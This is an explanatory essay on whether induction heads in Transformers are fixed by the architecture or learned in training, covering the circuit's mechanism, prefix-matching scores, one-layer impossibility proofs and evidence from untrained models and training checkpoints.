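# Are Induction Heads Built into the Transformer or Learned in Training?

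## What an induction head is, and three meanings of "built in"

An induction head is a small component that continues repeated patterns inside a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. If a text contains "A B" and later reaches A again, the induction head finds the B that followed A last time and makes the model more likely to predict B now. The name comes from inductive reasoning, which here means inferring that B will probably follow A because it did before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic discovered such heads in two-layer Transformers and described them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for them in 34 Transformers over the course of training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

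Induction heads matter because they may explain much of in-context learning, which is better prediction from material in the prompt without any change to the model. Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that induction heads account for most of it. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small models but only correlational for large ones. Induction heads also matter in speech recognition, though nobody put them there for that purpose. In *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026) fed speech into three language models trained only on text, then cut the ten strongest induction heads off from the speech. In one model, Gemma 2-2B, the word error rate rose from about 4% to between 23% and 54%, while cutting off ten other heads from the same layers changed almost nothing.

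Whether induction heads are part of the Transformer's design or learned in training depends on what "built in" means. People use the phrase in at least three ways, and telling them apart requires knowing what a Transformer's designers fix and what they leave unspecified.

### What the designers write down

A language model predicts the next token in a sequence, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

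The architecture is the fixed computation that produces those logits: the layers, the form of attention, how the model encodes position, and the connections between parts. The weights are the numbers inside it, often billions of them. Designers write the architecture but not the weights.

At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as a vector for the token at that position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for a standard layer as

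new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output,

where the MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Because layers add to the stream, what an early layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

Only attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector x at each position by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. Position t's score for position j is the dot product of t's query and j's key, divided by the square root of their dimension d. Softmax over the positions up to t turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds it to the residual stream at t. Elhage and colleagues stress that W_Q and W_K, which determine where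 the head attends, are separable from W_V and W_O, which determine what information it moves from there to t.

This recipe contains no instructions for handling repetition, such as looking for an earlier copy of the current token or fetching the token that came after it.

Before training, a random number generator sets the weights. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) gives the usual reasons for this. Random values break the symmetry between units (identical heads would receive identical updates and stay identical), and a careful choice of scale keeps the numbers inside the network from growing too large or shrinking toward zero. Such schemes encode nothing about any particular task, though they do affect where training starts. Gradient descent then measures how badly the model predicted the actual next token, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter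 that error, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times. Barez and colleagues point out that we specify this learning process but not what the model learns.

### The circuit at work on "A B C A B"

Suppose the text so far is "A B C A B". B appeared once before, followed by C, so a model that continues the pattern should predict C. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traces the same five-token example. Making this prediction takes two kinds of attention head, in different layers.

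The earlier one is a previous-token head. From every position it attends one step back, and it writes the identity of the token it finds there into the current position's residual stream. Each position then holds its own token plus a mark that records the token before it:

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Does it match a query for B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | start of text | no |
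| 2 | B | preceded by A | no |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | yes |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |
| 5 | B | preceded by A | no |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, it forms its query from the current token, B. It forms its keys from the marks, not from the tokens next to them. Only the key at position 3 matches the query, so nearly all of the attention goes there. The value at position 3 carries the identity of C, and the head's output raises the logit of C.

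Each key describes the token one position earlier, so the head attends to the token after the earlier B at position 2. A head that simply matched copies of the current token would attend to position 2 and retrieve B, which does not help predict C. Elhage and colleagues call this offset the central trick of the mechanism. They call the arrangement K-composition, meaning that a later head computes its keys from what an earlier head wrote.

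A little algebra shows why the trick works for any token. Write e_B and e_C for the vectors of B and C, and let M stand for the product W_O W_V of the previous-token head. If we ignore everything else in the network, the residual stream at position 3 is e_C + M e_B. The induction head's score for that position, before the division by √d, is therefore

(W_Q e_B) · (W_K e_C) + (W_Q e_B) · (W_K M e_B).

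The part containing e_C depends on B and C as a pair, so it can only express a fixed tendency, such as one particular word attending to another. The remaining part compares B with B. If the matrices multiply out to roughly a multiple of the identity, that part is large whenever the two tokens are the same, whichever token it is. This is why an induction head does not need a stored table of word pairs and can continue a sequence of tokens that never appeared together in the training data. It is also why the circuit needs heads in two layers, because without the mark, a position's score could not depend on the token before it.

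Circuits in trained models are messier than the diagram. Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that loosely matched several preceding tokens rather than exactly matching one. The heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing when there was no earlier occurrence to match. In one 12-layer model, Fittschen and colleagues identified two previous-token heads and four induction heads, all of which depended on components in the lowest layer. "Circuit" refers to this whole assembly, while "induction head" refers only to the later heads that do the matching and copying. Elhage and colleagues also point out that some architectures allow a different algorithm for induction. If the residual stream contains explicit position information, heads can work with the positions themselves. The architecture therefore does not determine whether a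 model will perform induction or how it would do so.

### How researchers decide that a head is an induction head

In a two-layer model one can read the mechanism off the weight matrices. In a large model that is much harder, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do. Give the model a sequence of random tokens, then the same sequence again. A head is an induction head if it has two properties on this input:

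- Prefix matching: from a token in the repeat, the head attends to the token that came right after the same token's earlier occurrence.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The tokens have to be random because a head can succeed on ordinary text in too many other ways. For example, a head that attends to any plausible next word could look very much like an induction head on English prose. With random tokens, only the repetition helps predict what comes next.

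The usual measure of the first property is the prefix-matching score. Let the sequence have N tokens, so that the repeat occupies positions N+1 to 2N, and let a(t, j) be the attention weight from position t to position j. In the form that Fedorchenko and Alumäe use, the score is

PM = [a(N+1, 2) + a(N+2, 3) + … + a(2N−1, N)] / (N−1).

For "A B C A B C", with N = 3, this averages the attention from the second A to the first B and from the second B to the first C. The average omits the second C because nothing follows C in the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.005 for sequences of 128 tokens. Fittschen and colleagues measured about 0.006 in a model with random weights.

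Researchers disagree about whether a high prefix-matching score is enough to identify an induction head. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that it is, because copying ability is spread over nearly all heads and so does not single out any of them. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment that suggests otherwise. In a search for the training examples that promote induction heads, a probe based only on where a head attends did worse than one that also used what the head writes. The two positions are compatible. Prefix matching is a good way to find candidates, since Olsson and colleagues found that the heads with the highest scores tend to copy as well. But a head that attends to the right place and writes nothing useful has not completed the pattern, so an account of where induction heads come from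 has to explain both where they attend and what they write.

The scores also form a continuum, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. Fittschen and colleagues use 0.3. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more elaborate rule that cuts the ranked list of heads at the bend in their scores, drops heads that score 0.1 or less, and keeps every head above 0.3. In both cases, researchers apply the label "induction head" after measuring the heads, and the model's code contains no such label.

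### The same code with different weights

How can one formula produce both a head that attends everywhere and a head that attends to exactly the right token? Take a head that has 128 positions to choose from. Suppose the correct position gets a score of b and the other 127 get 0. Since e^0 = 1, softmax gives the correct position an attention weight of

e^b / (e^b + 127).

At b = 0 this is 1/128, or 0.008, and the head attends to every position equally. At b = 5 it is 0.54, and at b = 10 it is 0.994. The code is the same in all three cases, and only the weights differ. The number b is a dot product of a query and a key, which are computed using weight matrices. Doubling every entry of W_Q, for example, doubles every score.

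Real heads don't fit this formula exactly. Fittschen and colleagues set the weights of an induction circuit by hand so that matching tokens scored 12 on average. The formula gives such a head a score above 0.99, but theirs scored between 0.74 and 0.81 before any training, presumably because matches vary in strength and the other positions do not all score exactly zero.

The formula also shows that scores from different papers may not be comparable. Fedorchenko and Alumäe test with sequences of 50 tokens, while *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000. A head with b = 5 would average about 0.67 on the short test and about 0.09 on the long one, because attention is divided among more positions. It would pass a cut-off of 0.3 only on the short test.

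### A misleading noun

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, state that induction heads are "not a modified type of attention head" and that regular attention heads learn the mechanism during standard training. To support this, they trained a small model, with two layers of one head each, on a matching task. Both heads ran the same computation but learned different weights. The weights of one made each position attend to the position before it, and the weights of the other matched the current token against what the first had fetched. This is a toy model, but the claim that induction heads are not a separate type can be checked without the experiment, because the code of any standard Transformer has one definition of an attention head and uses it for every head.

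Why does it need saying at all? I suspect not many readers would ask whether a "copying behavior" comes with the architecture.

The term "induction head" can mislead because "head" usually names a part that the designers chose and counted. If a configuration file specifies 12 layers with 12 heads each, the finished model has 144 heads. "Induction head" sounds like another item on that parts list. Olsson and colleagues introduce it as "a special kind of attention head", which is accurate about its behaviour, but it is constructed like any other attention head. It takes on its special role during training, much as a bedroom on a floor plan becomes a nursery after the family moves in.

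Muşat and colleagues use "induction head" for the pair of heads together, while Elhage and colleagues use it only for the later one. The narrower usage is more convenient here, so "induction head" will mean the later head and "induction circuit" will mean the pair.

### Three meanings of "built in"

**Specified in the code.** In the strictest sense, a feature is built in if the architecture guarantees it whatever values the weights take. For example, attention weights always sum to 1, and in a language model no position can attend to a later one. Showing that induction is built in this way would require finding an operation in the code that compares tokens and passes on the token that followed the match. A single setting of the weights under which the same code performs no induction would disprove it.

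Fedorchenko and Alumäe describe a related case, differential attention, which is built into some architectures and which training approximates in other models. In the built-in version, a head computes two attention patterns and subtracts a multiple of one from the other, which cancels attention to irrelevant positions. The three ordinary language models in the speech study do not have this subtraction in their code, but Fedorchenko and Alumäe found a pair of regular heads in each model whose outputs roughly cancel in the same way. Observing such behaviour therefore does not show whether it came from a designer or from training.

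**Present in the weights at initialisation.** The random starting weights might already contain induction heads, even if nothing in the code specifies them. Fittschen and colleagues showed that this is possible in principle by setting a circuit's weights by hand. Their heads performed prefix matching before the first training step, in an architecture with no special code. Running the repeated-sequence measurement on untrained models with many different seeds would test whether ordinary random initialisation ever does the same. High scores would confirm the claim, and scores near chance in every head would refute it.

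This test would miss a weaker version, in which the random draw of starting weights contains no working induction head but still gives one particular head an advantage. To check for this, one can train the same starting weights several times, with the data in a different order each time, and see whether the same heads become induction heads in every run.

**Made likely by the architecture's inductive bias.** An inductive bias is a tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions more readily than others. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that Transformers lack innate knowledge of language but are not blank slates, because they have biases that apply across many domains. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) compares the biases of large networks to soft prior probabilities rather than hard limits on what a network can learn. In this sense,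 "built in" is a matter of degree, and the architecture could make induction much more likely even if every model has to learn it in training.

Testing whether the architecture contributes requires changing it while keeping the data and training method fixed, then recording how often and how soon induction heads form. If a change in the connections between layers makes them appear much earlier, the architecture was contributing. If very different architectures acquire the mechanism equally readily from the same data, there is little reason to credit the Transformer's design in particular. It is easy to mistake an effect of the design for an effect of the data, or the reverse. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported that models learned induction easily on synthetic data with a context of only four tokens, and he took the minimum context length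 to be a property of the data more than of the model.

Starting weights are also a source of bias. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) cites a network that learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples when an earlier round of training had chosen its starting weights, while the same architecture needed roughly 20,000 examples without that earlier round. In the paper's own experiments, starting weights chosen this way reduced the differences between architectures and sometimes removed them. Comparing networks therefore reveals the effect of architecture only if their starting weights are comparable too.

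Induction heads appear very regularly, and this is the fact most likely to mislead. Olsson and colleagues saw them in language models of every size they trained with more than one layer, always within a short period early in training. We would expect this regularity if the mechanism were in the code, but also if a strong bias were combined with text full of repetition. Counting induction heads in trained models cannot separate these explanations, so the evidence has to come from what the architecture can compute at all and what its heads do before training.

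## Proofs of what the architecture can and cannot compute

A standard Transformer with one attention layer cannot contain an induction head. Such a head would have to score each position by the token before it, but in the first layer each key depends only on the token at its own position and, in some designs, on that position's place in the sequence. Adding heads or making them wider doesn't help, because every head in the layer has the same limitation.

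Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer model without MLPs amounts to a table of word pairs plus a set of "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together make some next token more likely. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the model raises the probability of "mind". A head stores where to attend separately from what the attended token promotes, so a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … in bay".

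In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied earlier tokens. They attended to tokens that could plausibly come next and made them more likely. This copying relies on pair statistics stored in the weights, so it fails on repeated random tokens.

### How large one layer would have to be

A model might still solve the induction task without an induction head. Its heads could together carry the whole text to the last position, where the rest of the network could work out the answer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that this takes a very large model.

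In their version of the task, the model reads n tokens. At each position it must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. They measure the model's size as h × m × p, where h is the number of heads, m is the dimension of the vectors and p is the number of bits of precision. They prove that for a one-layer transformer to solve the task, hmp must grow at least in proportion to n, even if the alphabet has only three symbols.

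The proof turns the Transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of k bits. Bob has an index i and wants to know the i-th bit of her string. Only Alice may send a message, and she doesn't know i. She must send at least k bits. If she sent fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would sometimes get the wrong answer.

Now write their problem as a text. Put one of Bob's symbols in front of each of Alice's bits: a question mark before the i-th bit and a 0 before all the others. Then add a final question mark. If Alice has 1 0 1 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the text is

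0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?

The earlier question mark is followed by 0, the bit Bob wants. A model that solves the induction task therefore also solves Bob's problem.

With one layer, Alice could use such a model to send a short message. A head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all tokens, and the sums in that average split into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's. Her keys and values depend only on her own tokens and their positions, and both of them know the final query, so she can compute her part alone. For each head she sends the average of her values (m numbers) and the logarithm of their total weight (one number), rounded to a few times p bits each. Bob adds his part and runs the rest of the model. The message has at most C × hmp bits for some constant C, and it must have at least k. Since n = 2k + 1,

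hmp ≥ (n − 1) / 2C.

This scheme fails when the transformer has a second layer. After the first layer, the position of each of Alice's bits can record the preceding symbol, which belongs to Bob, so Alice can't compute her second-layer keys without knowing his index.

Sanford and colleagues note that two layers solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and precision proportional to log n, if the alphabet has at most n symbols. Going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies the one-layer requirement by a thousand but only doubles the precision that two layers need.

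They say a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one, because n is exponential in log n. This is easy to misstate, and *Momentum Attention* (2026) does so by saying the width must be exponential in the sequence length, when it only needs to be linear. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) and *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) both state the result correctly.

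### What the bound assumes

The theorem covers any token embedding, any way of encoding absolute position and any function after the attention layer, so even an enormous MLP at the end would not make up for a small attention layer. It does assume finite precision, but this is a mild assumption because real models use 16 or 32 bits per number. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, points out that with unlimited precision a single attention layer could write the whole input into the digits of a number, and a large enough MLP could then compute anything from it. He therefore limits the size of the MLP instead of the precision. For a related task, applying a function twice, he proves that either the dimension or the MLP must still grow as a power of the input length. The hard inputs in his proof also reduce to looking up one bit by its index, so his method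 would probably extend to induction, though he doesn't prove that.

A more practical limit is that the bound concerns growth, so it is little help in judging any particular small model. Elhage and colleagues typically used 12 heads, vectors of 768 dimensions and a context of 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits per number, hmp is about 147,000, while Alice would have only about 1,000 bits to send. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer model of that size solving the three-symbol task. But the model would have to pack and unpack the text in some contrived way, because the argument about keys rules out an induction head in one standard layer of any size.

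*Phase Space Attention* (2026) reports induction in a single layer, using attention with an added "momentum" term of strength γ. Momentum here means the change from one position to the next, so each key also carries information about its neighbour. Performance peaks near γ = 4, while the control with γ = 0, which is ordinary attention, stays at chance (about 1.6%), as the argument about keys predicts. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires each key to come from one position. Neither do "smeared keys", which blend each key with the one before it. A layer whose heads run one after another is also consistent with the theorem, because the later head reads what the earlier one wrote, which makes two steps of attention.

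### Why two layers are enough

With a previous-token head in the first layer, part of the induction head's score compares the current token with the one before each earlier position. Elhage and colleagues write that part, for all tokens and positions at once, as

Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W.

The symbol ⊗ joins three separate choices. Id, the identity matrix, means that the query comes from the current token alone. A_prev is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, and its place in the middle means that the key at each position comes from the token one step back. W is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and it gives the score for each pair. Put together, the score from position t to position j is

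W[token at t, token at j − 1].

In a first-layer head, the middle factor can only be Id, so the score is W[token at t, token at j], the kind that produces skip-trigrams. Prefix matching requires W to be large on its diagonal and small elsewhere.

This table is the product of the token embeddings, the W_V and W_O of the previous-token head, and the W_Q and W_K of the induction head, and the model does not store it separately. With 50,000 tokens it would have 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. If these are mostly positive, tokens tend on average to match themselves. Olsson and colleagues report that this term drove the attention of every induction head in those small models. The trained version did not match the formula exactly, though. In one model, the first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, but also a little to the current token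 and the token two back.

In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti and colleagues give an explicit construction with one head in each layer. The first head uses position embeddings to find the previous token and copies a remapped version of that token's vector to the current position. The residual stream there then holds both the current token and the previous one, and the remapping keeps the two distinguishable.

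### Matching more than one token

An induction head that matches a single token is often too crude, because common words have many different successors. Theorists study longer matches with Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols. A good way to predict an unknown chain is to find every earlier place where the last k symbols occurred and count what came next. With k = 1 and the text "A B A C A B A", the earlier A's were followed by B, C and B, so the estimate is two thirds for B and one third for C. The task in the one-layer theorem is slightly different because it uses only the most recent match.

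The obvious construction has two layers, with k heads in the first, one for each step back. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, found others that need only one head per layer. In one, each layer doubles the stretch of text that a position describes, so the number of layers grows with log k. They give the count as log₂(k + 1), rounded up, but that can't be exactly right, because at k = 1 it gives a single layer, which the one-layer bound forbids. Their outline appears to need one more layer to do the matching. Another construction needs only three layers for any k, using MLPs and layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position.

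*What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote et al., 2025) reduced this to two layers with one head each, again for any k. The first head attends to the k preceding tokens with weights in the ratio 3, 9, 27 and so on, from nearest to farthest. If the preceding tokens are "A B", it writes a vector proportional to 9A + 3B, and if they are "B A", it writes one proportional to 9B + 3A. The vector therefore records order as well as content, and no two different strings of k tokens produce the same vector.

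To find a match, each earlier position needs a summary of the k tokens before it, while the last position needs one that includes its own token. Previous constructions used an extra head or layer to get both. Ekbote and colleagues have the MLP compute the second summary from the first by removing the oldest token and adding the current one. The second attention head then compares the summaries and attends to the earlier positions where they agree.

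Rajaraman and colleagues proved, under an assumption about the attention patterns, that a Transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs or layer normalisation needs at least 1 + log₂(k − 2) layers to match k tokens, for k of 3 or more. For k = 10 that is four layers, but two are enough with MLPs and normalisation, so an impossibility proof for a simplified Transformer may not hold for the real one.

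### Pointer arithmetic, a different algorithm

Elhage and colleagues use the term "pointer arithmetic" for the position-based algorithm for induction. The model finds where the current token last occurred, adds one to that position, and attends to the token there. The Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series that published their paper, also has a set of exercises in which readers build this algorithm by hand.

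Adding one is easy if the embedding represents position n by the pair (cos αn, sin αn) for some angle α. Then

cos α(n + 1) = cos α · cos αn − sin α · sin αn
sin α(n + 1) = sin α · cos αn + cos α · sin αn.

The multipliers cos α and sin α don't depend on n, so the same rotation matrix moves every position forward by one. The induction head's weights can include this matrix.

In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), Ji-An and colleagues set the two algorithms side by side. On "A B C A B" they differ as follows:

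| | Marking the previous token | Pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head attends | from position 3 to position 2 | from position 5 to position 2 |
| It copies | the token B | the position, 2 |
| Induction head's query | the token B | the position 2, rotated to 3 |
| Key that matches | "preceded by B", at position 3 | the position 3 |
| Token retrieved | C | C |

Pointer arithmetic uses Q-composition, in which the later head computes its query, rather than its keys, from what an earlier head wrote. Both algorithms end with attention on position 3, so a high prefix-matching score doesn't show which one a model uses.

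Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, which has position embeddings in its residual stream. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained add position information only when they compute queries and keys, so no head can copy it elsewhere. The popular rotary encoding has the same effect. This design choice makes pointer arithmetic harder but may not rule it out. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) constructs a three-layer induction head without position encoding, using an earlier theorem that one Transformer block can recover the positions. A deeper rotary model could in principle recover positions in the same way and then calculate with them.

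Masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text, use a different arrangement, since a blank has no token of its own to match. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found in six such models that an earlier head writes the neighbouring token into both the blank and the answer's position, and the induction head compares the two copies. This combination of Q-composition and K-composition contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, while no other term reached 2.4. Some of these induction heads match on the following token instead of the preceding one.

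### From "can represent" to "built in"

These constructions don't show that induction is built into a two-layer Transformer in the strict sense. Setting the induction head's W_Q to zero in any of them makes every score equal, so the head attends evenly to everything and induction stops, even though the code is unchanged.

Many useless circuits fit the transformer architecture as well as the induction circuit does, so its neat fit doesn't show that the design implicitly contains it. For example, moving the large entries of the matrix W off the diagonal can make A match C, B match Q, and so on through the alphabet. When the head reads A, it then finds the token that followed C. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to pair 26 letters like this, and a two-layer model with enough dimensions can represent all of them. Ordinary induction is the one case in which each letter matches itself. The possibility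 proof doesn't favour this case, so something else, such as the repetition in the training text, must explain why trained models learn it.

The impossibility result is stronger evidence because it holds for all weights, including any that training could reach. It shows that whether induction heads can form depends on the connections between layers, which is relevant to the third meaning of "built in", the architecture's inductive bias. It doesn't show that a model with the right connections will form them. Neither kind of proof shows what random initial weights contain.

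Ekbote and colleagues say that their construction comes with no guarantee that gradient descent would find it, and they prove convergence only for k = 1, with most of the network fixed near its ideal values. The gap between what a transformer can compute and what training finds can be very wide. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025), Wang and colleagues study a task in which the model must chain k look-ups, each of size N. About N × k examples contain enough information to learn the task, but a learner given only approximate averages over the data, a common stand-in for gradient descent, needs a number of examples or steps that grows exponentially with k.

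Training sometimes finds the construction used in a proof. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) covers a harder form of induction in which the model makes k jumps through the text. In its theoretical solution, the number of jumps roughly doubles with each layer, and the attention heads of the trained models followed the same pattern. Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer model on third-order Markov chains. Its first head attended to the three preceding tokens, with weights that increased from nearest to farthest, much as in their proof.

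A failed training run is also poor evidence of what an architecture can represent. Rajaraman and colleagues report that in earlier work, two-layer models with one head per layer trained on these chains did no better than predicting from one preceding token. When Rajaraman and colleagues trained such single-head models for longer, two-layer models learned chains with k = 4, and three-layer models learned chains with k = 8.

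## Untrained models and models saved during training

The simplest way to find out whether induction heads are present at initialisation is to test a network before any training. Fittschen and colleagues did this with a model of 127 million parameters, using 16 repeated sequences of 128 random tokens. With random weights, they measured a prefix-matching score of about 0.006. They put chance at 1/128, or about 0.008.

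The untrained network's average of 0.006 is close to chance, even though it is below 1/128, which is only a rough figure for chance. A token in the repeat can attend to the whole first copy and to the repeat so far, a total of between 129 and 255 positions, so perfectly even attention scores only about 0.005. The low average also suggests that no head reached the cut-off of 0.3 by luck. If one of the model's 144 heads had reached it while the other 143 attended evenly, the average would be about 0.0075.

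Random weights should give this result, because the queries and keys they produce have dot products close to zero. Random initialization would create an induction head only if it happened to make each of the 16,000 tokens in the vocabulary match itself more strongly than it matches any other.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports the same result in a larger model, Pythia 1B. Pythia is a family of public models from the research group EleutherAI, which released 154 checkpoints of each. After one training step, the head that later became Pythia 1B's strongest induction head gave the correct token no more attention than it gave the others.

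The untrained network rules out two of the three meanings of "built in". Its weights contain no working induction head, and it runs the same code as the trained model, so the code doesn't guarantee induction either.

The random starting weights might still favour particular heads, even if those heads don't work before training. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model three times from the same starting weights, but with different data orders, tokenizers and token embeddings. Induction heads formed in 12 different places, and no two runs had one in common. This test could have missed an advantage that depended on particular embeddings, but the other starting weights evidently don't determine which heads become induction heads.

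### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training. At each checkpoint, they compared the model's loss at the 50th token of a text with its loss at the 500th. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. A lower loss at the 500th token means that the model is using the extra context, and they used the size of the gap to measure in-context learning.

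For roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, the gap stayed below 0.15 nats. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. At 0.15 nats the factor is only 1.16. Prefix-matching scores also rose sharply between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. One-layer models showed neither change, as expected from the argument about keys.

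The phase change is visible in the overall loss curve as a bump, where the loss briefly falls faster again after levelling off. Olsson and colleagues found no other place where the curve bends that way. Because the curve averages over a huge number of tokens, whatever causes the bump must affect predictions widely. No scheduled change in the learning rate or other settings coincided with the bump.

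*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* compares predictions before and after the phase change on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Most of the differences involved repeated tokens. The later model was much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. It was worse at the first "Mrs Potter", where an induction head would wrongly predict "Dursley" because that name had followed "Mrs" both times before.

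Olsson and colleagues give three reasons for caution about concluding that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning:

- They had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising.
- A shared cause might lie behind both changes. Perhaps the model learns at this point to pass information between layers in general, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form.
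- A constant gap of 0.4 nats doesn't imply a constant mechanism. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving, so keeping the same gap probably gets harder and may require new mechanisms.

These doubts are about what induction heads do for the model. They don't affect the most important finding here, that the heads score low before the window and high after it. The architecture is the same at every checkpoint, so it can't by itself explain the difference.

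Later work supports the last of these cautions. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tracked seven Pythia models and found that induction scores rose sharply near step 1,000 of 143,000, then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt, emerged around step 16,000. Accuracy on tasks demonstrated this way began to rise as the induction heads formed and kept improving long afterwards.

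### How regular is the timing?

A particular stretch of text does not seem to set off the phase change. Olsson and colleagues mention in a footnote that nearly all their models saw the same tokens in the same order, but they got the same phase change when they trained some small models on other data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly through training, and masking 95% of the samples in the window where these heads normally emerge did not stop them from developing.

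Induction heads emerge at about the same point in training in Pythia models as in Anthropic's. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that induction heads emerged in most of them soon after 2 billion tokens. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads, which the induction circuit depends on, emerge at roughly the same checkpoints in every seed of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model.

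Induction heads can form after far fewer than 2.5 billion tokens. In the models that Fittschen and colleagues trained from random weights, the heads formed after 15 to 30 million words, or about 20 to 40 million tokens, which is roughly a hundred times fewer. The difference is much smaller when measured in weight updates. Their batches contained 16,384 tokens, so the heads formed after about 1,300 to 2,600 updates. Pythia's batches contained about 2.1 million tokens, and its induction heads appeared after about 1,000 updates. If induction heads form after a similar number of tokens in different models, that may therefore be partly because the models had similar training settings.

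### Assembly before the jump

The induction circuit starts to form well before the abrupt rise in the prefix-matching score. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed a 3-million-parameter model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs over 50,000 training steps. According to earlier work on the same model, most of the rise in prefix-matching scores came between about steps 9,000 and 17,500. K-composition between the previous-token heads and the induction heads had been growing since about step 2,000.

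Wang and colleagues also perturbed the weights of one head slightly and recorded how the loss on a particular continuation varied with the overall loss. This measure doesn't depend on attention patterns. For continuations that repeat an earlier pair of tokens, it rose slowly from around step 2,000 and faster from shortly before step 10,000. This supports the same timetable, but the evidence comes from the same small model.

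Xu found something similar in the Pythia 1B head that became the model's strongest induction head. The middle column below shows the participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions the head's outputs take over 2,000 test sequences. The last column compares the head's attention to the correct token with its attention to other positions, where 1 means no preference.

| Tokens seen in training | Variety of output | Relative attention to the correct token |
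|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 134 million | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 536 million | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

By 536 million tokens, the head's output had become ten times as varied, though the head still attended less to the correct token than to the average position. What the head will become can't be predicted from this early rise in variation, because Xu saw the same rise in heads that ended up doing something else.

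Both cases suggest that the score jumps when a partly assembled circuit begins to work. Under softmax, attention to the right token stays tiny until that token's pre-softmax score is several units above the rest. The weights can therefore improve steadily while the attention pattern barely changes, and then the pattern can change suddenly.

### The same function in different heads

Xu tested whether the heads that form in the phase change stay induction heads in three models of similar size, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu reports testing ten checkpoints per model in the paper's main account, but gives eight for OLMoE in the limitations section. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it attended to the correct token at least 50 times as strongly as the baseline.

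Judging by the induction heads present at the end of training, the circuit seems to form very early. Two thirds of those heads were present after 2% of training in Pythia, 0.3% in OLMo and 0.8% in OLMoE. That fraction is less precise than it sounds, because it means two of three heads in Pythia and OLMo, and seems to mean two of four, or half, in OLMoE.

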